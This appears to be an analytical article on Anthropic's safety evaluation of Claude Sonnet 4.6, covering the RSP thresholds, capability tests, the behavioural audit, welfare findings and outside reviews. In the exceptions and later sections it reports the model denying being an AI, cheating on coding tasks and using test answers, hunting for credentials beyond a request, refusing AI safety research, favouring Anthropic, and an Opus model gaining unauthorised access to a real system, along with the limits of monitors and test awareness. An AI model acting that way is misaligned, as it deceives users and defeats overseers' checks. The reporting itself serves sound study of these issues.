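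### Child safety

On child safety, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 behaved appropriately in 95% of longer conversations and Sonnet 4.5 in 98%, a difference within the margins of error. When the user's intentions were unclear, Sonnet 4.6 sometimes gave too much detail about threats to children or suggested direct ways to contact minors. Claude.ai is only for adults, but other companies can use the API to build products for minors if they add safeguards.

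In June, Sonnet 4.6 scored 92% on the API but 85% with the claude.ai system prompt. Anthropic doesn't explain the drop. Sonnet 5 improved with the prompt, from 88% to 96%. Developers should therefore test a protective prompt separately for each risk and each model.

### Political balance

Anthropic tests political balance with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same request written from opposite political sides. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives the example of a healthcare policy request with a Democratic and a Republican version. Another Claude model checks whether the two answers are similar in depth and quality, whether they acknowledge other views, and whether the model being tested refuses.

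| Measure | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | 98.4% | 98.2% | 94.2% |
| Acknowledges opposing views | 32.1% | 44.6% | 26.2% |
| Refusals | 4.5% | 4.5% | 2.2% |

Sonnet 4.6 can score 98.4% on even-handedness and still leave out opposing views two thirds of the time, because equally persuasive essays for each party count as equal treatment even if neither mentions a counterargument. The grader sees both essays, but a user who asks for one side may read only that side. A one-sided essay is fine for preparing for a debate, but less so for forming an opinion.

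The tests also used the claude.ai system prompt, which includes an instruction to be even-handed. Without it, Sonnet 5's even-handedness score fell from 95.7% to 86.2%, so Sonnet 4.6 may also have been less balanced in apps built on the API. Sonnet 5.5 scores 99.0% on claude.ai and acknowledges other views 60.2% of the time, although Anthropic has changed the grading slightly since February.

The language of a question may also affect political balance. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that prompt language affected political neutrality about five times as much as the choice of model, and that the effect depended on the topic. Differences in translated wording may explain part of this, and the finding is not a measurement of Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic doesn't break down its political results by language, so the 98.4% is weak evidence of how the model handles politics in languages such as Hindi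 or Arabic.

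## The alignment assessment and the decision to release

Before releasing a model, Anthropic also judges whether it is capable enough to help cause a catastrophe and whether it is aligned, meaning that it acts as the people responsible for it intend. Anthropic makes these judgements because people may get past a model's refusals, and because refusals don't prevent harm the model causes on its own initiative. For Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic based much of both judgements on its work on Opus 4.6.

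### The thresholds in force at the release

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. The policy groups these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a deployment standard against misuse by users and a security standard against theft of the model's weights. ASL-3 safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the weights from thieves who aren't working for a state.

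Anthropic uses capability thresholds to decide when a model needs more protection. The table describes the four thresholds in plain words. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI R&D for AI research and development.

| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic then needs |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use such a weapon | ASL-3 |
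| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state that already has experts | ASL-4, which the policy had yet to spell out |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up the development of more capable AI | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |

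The research thresholds exist because a model that can do AI research could help build a more capable model, which could do the research even faster.

### Why Sonnet 4.6 got the shorter assessment

The policy requires a full assessment only if a model is "notably more capable" than the last model that received one. That means either an improvement on automated tests for dangerous capabilities equivalent to four times the effective computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements in training and use. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 with a full assessment twelve days earlier, and Sonnet 4.6 generally scored below it. Anthropic therefore gave Sonnet 4.6 a preliminary assessment and released it under ASL-3, like Opus 4.6.

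A preliminary assessment consists of automated tests. Anthropic skipped the trials in which people attempt a task with the model's help and the sessions in which experts probe it for dangerous knowledge. It also didn't ask its government partners to test the model before release, though it had done so for earlier models. To keep refusals from hiding what the model could do, Anthropic tested several versions from different stages of training, including one without safety training, and used the highest score.

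Anthropic summarises the result as "at or below the level of Claude Opus 4.6", which is true of most tests but not all. Sonnet scored 0.84 on one long virology task, and Opus scored 0.79. Sonnet was also slightly better at hard software problems and, on average, at speeding up low-level code. Anthropic's statement that Sonnet did worse than earlier models on all the CBRN tests is also wrong, because Sonnet got 59.3% on a set of creative biology questions and Opus 4.5 got 52.4%. The summary should have matched the results, although these differences are small and probably wouldn't have changed the decision.

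Sonnet 4.6 clearly needed at least ASL-3. It exceeded the ASL-3 threshold of 0.8 on both long virology tasks and scored 39.7% on a set of illustrated virology questions on which experts average 22.1%. Whether it needed ASL-4 was harder to judge. It passed the lower of two thresholds on three of six computational biology tasks, and Anthropic took this as a sign that it would help a state programme no more than Opus 4.6 would.

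### The early-warning marks for AI research

Anthropic uses short research tasks as an early warning for AI R&D-4. A model that fails them can't replace a researcher, but passing them doesn't prove that it can.

| Task | Early-warning mark | Sonnet 4.6 | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times faster | 222.5 times (best attempt) | Yes |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 16.5 times | Yes |
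| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 12 points | 18.7 (best attempt) | Yes |
| Build software that helps a weaker model do better | 0.9 | 0.925 (best attempt) | Yes |
| Forecast a time series (hard version) | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.70 | No |
| Write a compiler for a new language (complex tests) | 90% | 67.3% | No |

Two forecasting attempts passed the threshold, but Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the model had used the test answers. On an earlier checkpoint, the 45 hardest problems of SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet solved an average of 21.7, less than one problem short of the 22.5 threshold.

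Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.6 crossed neither AI R&D-4 nor CBRN-4. It argued that a researcher's job takes coherent work with other people over long periods, which these tasks don't measure. But it repeated the Opus 4.5 system card's warning that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". For AI R&D-4, it placed the model in "a gray zone" and wrote that models with highly effective supporting software might be close to the threshold.

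A wrong verdict on AI R&D-4 would have changed little in practice, because Anthropic had already taken the required measures. It kept the weights under ASL-3 security and had published a written case for Opus 4.6, the *Sabotage Risk Report*. For Sonnet 4.6 it added a short analysis of why the same arguments applied. An error on CBRN-4 would have been more serious, since Anthropic hadn't yet defined the ASL-4 safeguards in its policy.

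(The policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks. Sonnet 4.6 solved 90% of a public set of hacking challenges on the first attempt and all of them within 30, so the test can no longer show whether a later model is more dangerous.)

### Sixteen employees

The verdict on Sonnet depends on its being weaker than Opus 4.6, so it can only be as sound as the verdict on Opus. Opus 4.6 had also exceeded most of the early-warning thresholds, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months of improvements to the software around it.

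The first answers were less clear. According to the Opus system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, 11 employees thought such a replacement unlikely, three thought it likely with improvements, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted the last five and reports that they either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Mowshowitz wondered whether the five had in effect been reminded how important it was not to say yes. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to ask again, because some of the five had given inconsistent answers, such as doubting that Opus could handle a week-long task. But it doesn't report asking the other 11 whether they had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction.

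Mowshowitz's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that survey respondents judged whether a replacement was more likely than not, whereas the policy is supposed to require ruling the capability out. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 out of 16.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, called the procedure "totally against the spirit of the original RSP". He thought the original commitments would probably have required Anthropic to pause development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called it "objectively nuts" but noted that almost nobody was pressing Anthropic or its competitors to do better. Mowshowitz thought that ASL-3 was the right level for Opus 4.6 and that the process was breaking down. That seems fair for Sonnet 4.6 too. Its lower scores give it some extra margin, though nobody knows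 how much.

In a February risk report, Anthropic made the related argument that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how risky they are, found in a review published in May that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

### What has replaced the thresholds

A week after releasing Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy that had governed the release. According to the company, version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover all its deployed models.

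The threshold for AI research now concerns the pace of the whole field. Version 3.1, from April, clarifies that AI must double that pace, so that two years of advances at the 2018–2024 rate would take one. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough. In its October summaries, Anthropic describes the threshold more loosely as AI that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where rapid progress could be dangerous.

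The weapons thresholds are now called CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1, which is much like the old CBRN-3, covers giving someone with a basic technical background significant help to make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers new weapons, and Anthropic revised its definition in May. The company treats Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Doubling the pace of the field is much harder for an AI than replacing a junior employee. Anthropic thus raised the threshold just as it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed the old one, although the risk reports now apply to models on either side of the new one. It is still uncertain whether models have crossed the new threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it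 plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

### How the behavioural audit works

Anthropic had another model investigate how Sonnet 4.6 tends to behave, since capability tests show only what a model could do. The other model was a version of Opus 4.5 without safety training, so it was willing to play a criminal or a dishonest employer.

The investigator starts from a short instruction, which might be to find out whether Sonnet will help a manager hide a safety problem from customers. It invents the company, writes the manager's messages and continues for as long as it needs, often over several conversations. It then grades the transcripts from 1 to 10 on dozens of traits, including deceiving users, flattering them and trying to avoid being shut down. Anthropic ran each of about 820 instructions four times, for about 3,280 investigations per model.

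In testing, Sonnet 4.6 showed less misaligned behaviour overall than any previous Claude model. It was also the least likely to cooperate with misuse or obey harmful instructions from developers, and the best at respecting explicit limits on its actions, avoiding flattery, and answering sensitive questions directly. It needlessly refused requests less often than Sonnet 4.5 but more often than Opus 4.6.

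Anthropic says it doesn't train its models on these scenarios, so direct training on them shouldn't explain the improvement. But the results influence its broader decisions about training, which over several generations could still favour models that do well in the audit.

Other checks gave similar results. Sonnet 4.6 never helped produce fake science in the 90 scenarios where Anthropic asked it to, while Opus 4.6 did once. Anthropic also found in testing that Sonnet 4.6 was less capable than Opus 4.6 of carrying out sabotage without getting caught.

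### The exceptions

Sonnet 4.6 sometimes denied being an AI. In one scenario, the developer instructed it to play a man called Alex on a chat platform and to deny being a bot. When the user asked whether Alex was real, the model answered that it was a person who liked hiking and cooking. Anthropic's rules forbid this even when a developer instructs the model to do it.

In a similar scenario, a user who described past medical trauma begged to know whether they were talking to a human. The model concluded in its reasoning that it should keep pretending to be human, but in its reply it admitted that it was an AI. Anthropic calls this mismatch harmless, and for the user it was. It is still a little awkward for the company, because safety researchers read a model's reasoning to predict what it will do, and here they would have predicted wrongly.

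The model also took more initiative than users expected, especially in coding. During Anthropic's internal trial, a user asked it to fetch some Slack messages. It searched the computer for a way to log in, including a key for decrypting the browser's cookies. Another Claude model monitored about 10% of its actions in Claude Code during this trial, and Anthropic found no sign of systematic deception. (The same tendency led to the unapproved workarounds on screen, the cheating on impossible coding tasks and, when the developer's instructions gave it a single goal, the lies in the vending simulation.)

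Sonnet 4.6 occasionally helped with harmful requests about drugs or explosives when the user wrote them in very technical language, even though it recognised what they were about. It was also more likely to help when a harmful request was part of a programming task.

Sonnet 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research substantially more often than Opus 4.6, though less often than the Claude 4.5 models. The test used requests from people who explained their background and project. Safety research often involves producing bad behaviour in order to study it, so a model can easily mistake it for misuse. These refusals hinder Anthropic, which uses Claude models in much of its own safety work.

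The model also showed a bias toward Anthropic. It would usually write a story about a competitor's AI discriminating against people, but when the story was about Claude, it often refused or wrote that an investigation had found no bias. When asked to gather information about an invented Anthropic decision that had been bad for safety, it occasionally declined, citing doubts about authenticity and the risk of a leak. Anthropic knows of no such refusal in real use, but the behavior is still a serious concern if the company wants its model to help uncover the company's own mistakes.

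### Sonnet 4.6 against other companies' models

Anthropic used Petri 2.0, its open-source version of the audit, to compare Sonnet 4.6 with other companies' models. It ran 362 investigations per model. Three models from different companies graded each transcript, and Anthropic averaged their scores.

Sonnet 4.6 did better on all five main measures than any competitor's model that Anthropic could test through an API. Those models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 models weren't yet available through an API.

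The mixed panel of graders makes this result more convincing than the internal audit. Anthropic still designed the tool, Petri, and ran the test. It may have more readily included behaviours it already trains its models to avoid, but anyone can download Petri and check.

### Model welfare

Anthropic also looks for signs of a model's welfare, in case AI models turn out to have interests that matter morally. It scored the audit transcripts for traits such as positive and negative emotion, self-image, inner conflict and the model's view of its situation.

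Sonnet 4.6 resembled Opus 4.6 on most of them. It expressed negative emotion slightly more often, but still rarely and mildly, and mostly when a user was at risk of harm. When asked directly about its fears, it once mentioned its own impermanence. In a few open-ended sessions where the investigator sent messages without content, it lapsed into something like bliss.

The clearest change was that Sonnet 4.6 viewed its situation more positively than other recent models did. It consistently expressed trust in Anthropic, even on subjects like its own retirement and human control over AI. Anthropic thinks this may come from new training to support Claude's "mental health". The training covers skills such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism.

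If training taught the model to speak calmly about its situation, its calm statements are weaker evidence of whether anything is wrong. The training may have improved the model's state, if it has one, or only changed what it says, and the transcripts would look the same either way. Anthropic suggests that the training may also explain some of the model's surprisingly positive views of the company in the audit. Anthropic's welfare findings on Sonnet 4.6 come mainly from the audit, whereas for Opus 4.6 it had also interviewed the model about its welfare and examined its internal workings.

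### How far "no signs of major concerns" holds

None of the exceptions above suggests that the model was pursuing a hidden aim, so they don't contradict Anthropic's launch-day conclusion. It is less certain that the assessment would have found a hidden aim if the model had one.

Anthropic acknowledges that the assessment was lighter than the one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not look inside the model for the causes of its behaviour, and it couldn't arrange an in-depth outside review of the model's alignment. It explains that the two models had similar training, Sonnet was less capable, and both Anthropic and the possible reviewers preferred to spend their time on the most advanced models. It still put considerable work into the assessment, including reading hundreds of transcripts by hand.

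Sonnet 4.6 may not have missed much outside scrutiny, judging by how little Opus 4.6 received. Mowshowitz points out that the UK AI Security Institute had only three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave no formal verdict on Opus because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested, and there was too little time to work out what that meant.

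Anthropic's reliance on its assessment of Opus 4.6 has looked weaker since September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real system in January 2026. The model was taking a hacking test and had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured. Anthropic didn't find the incident until August, six months after it had used its assessment of Opus to vouch for Sonnet. The model's mistake is understandable, but the late discovery is more troubling because it shows that a serious event could go unnoticed in Anthropic's own records. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as severe as the four already known.

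Claude models also did most of the grading. To check for bias, Anthropic had several models grade the same transcripts, labelled as written by either Claude or a competitor's model. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were measurably more lenient when the label said Claude. Opus 4.5, which graded the audit, favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points out of ten. Sonnet 4.6 fell in between, noticeably favouring Claude in three of the four versions of the test.

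This is a good answer for the audit, but Anthropic also used Sonnet 4.5, one of the more biased graders, to search 1,000 transcripts of the danger tests for signs that Sonnet 4.6 was deliberately underperforming. It found none, though Anthropic concedes that it could easily have missed subtle underperformance. Mowshowitz adds that a real grader might recognise Claude by its style, even without a label. The bias test can't detect that, because a different model wrote all of its transcripts.

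A model may behave better when it notices that it is being tested. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.2 for saying that it might be in a test. It could have hinted at this now and then, or about 2% of investigations could have scored 10 and the rest 1. Anthropic believes the model probably recognises tests more often than it says so. The company doesn't think this hides anything important, because the model also behaved well in ordinary use during the trial, and because of Anthropic's deeper work on Opus 4.6.

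The work on Opus is only partly reassuring. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signals for being in a test, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from developers. Those are two of the measures on which Sonnet 4.6 set records. Anthropic suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request. If so, it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal's request. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said more generally that it is getting harder to distinguish real alignment from "merely responding to the test".

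The model's written reasoning is one of the few ways to check. Anthropic states that it didn't reward or penalise the contents of Sonnet 4.6's reasoning during training, since doing so could teach a model to write what graders favour. In August, however, Anthropic disclosed lapses in this practice. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". If Sonnet 4.6 was one of those models, its reasoning is weaker evidence than the system card suggests.

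An audit of this size can also miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour never appears in 820 scenarios, its rate in such scenarios could still be as high as about one in 270. Anthropic designs the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower. But Sonnet 4.6 was the default model for everyone on the Free and Pro plans, so even very rare behaviour would have occurred somewhere.

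### METR's judgement on this kind of evidence

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) made a similar but much longer argument about newer, more capable models. The argument combines evidence that the models have limited ability to act covertly, experience with earlier models, alignment tests and monitoring. One of the limitations the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument.

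METR gave its opinion of the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, because of examples it left out of the public version.

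Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of the review's conclusions.

METR's reasoning supports the decision to release Sonnet 4.6 more than it supports the alignment assessment behind that decision. Sonnet 4.6 was less capable than the models in the August report, so the argument from limited capabilities is stronger, and a hidden flaw would probably have done limited damage. But the alignment evidence was thinner, and Anthropic couldn't be sure of finding such a flaw.

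Anthropic has since become more cautious about its models. In June, it rated the alignment risk of Sonnet 5 as very low, though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. In August, it raised its estimate for its models from very low to low because of the incidents during hacking tests, and it also rates Sonnet 5.5 as low.

Outside reviewers have also gained influence. Since April, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and the trust must approve the reviewers. For its November review of the section on automated research, METR received a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR was free to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the removals affected the findings.
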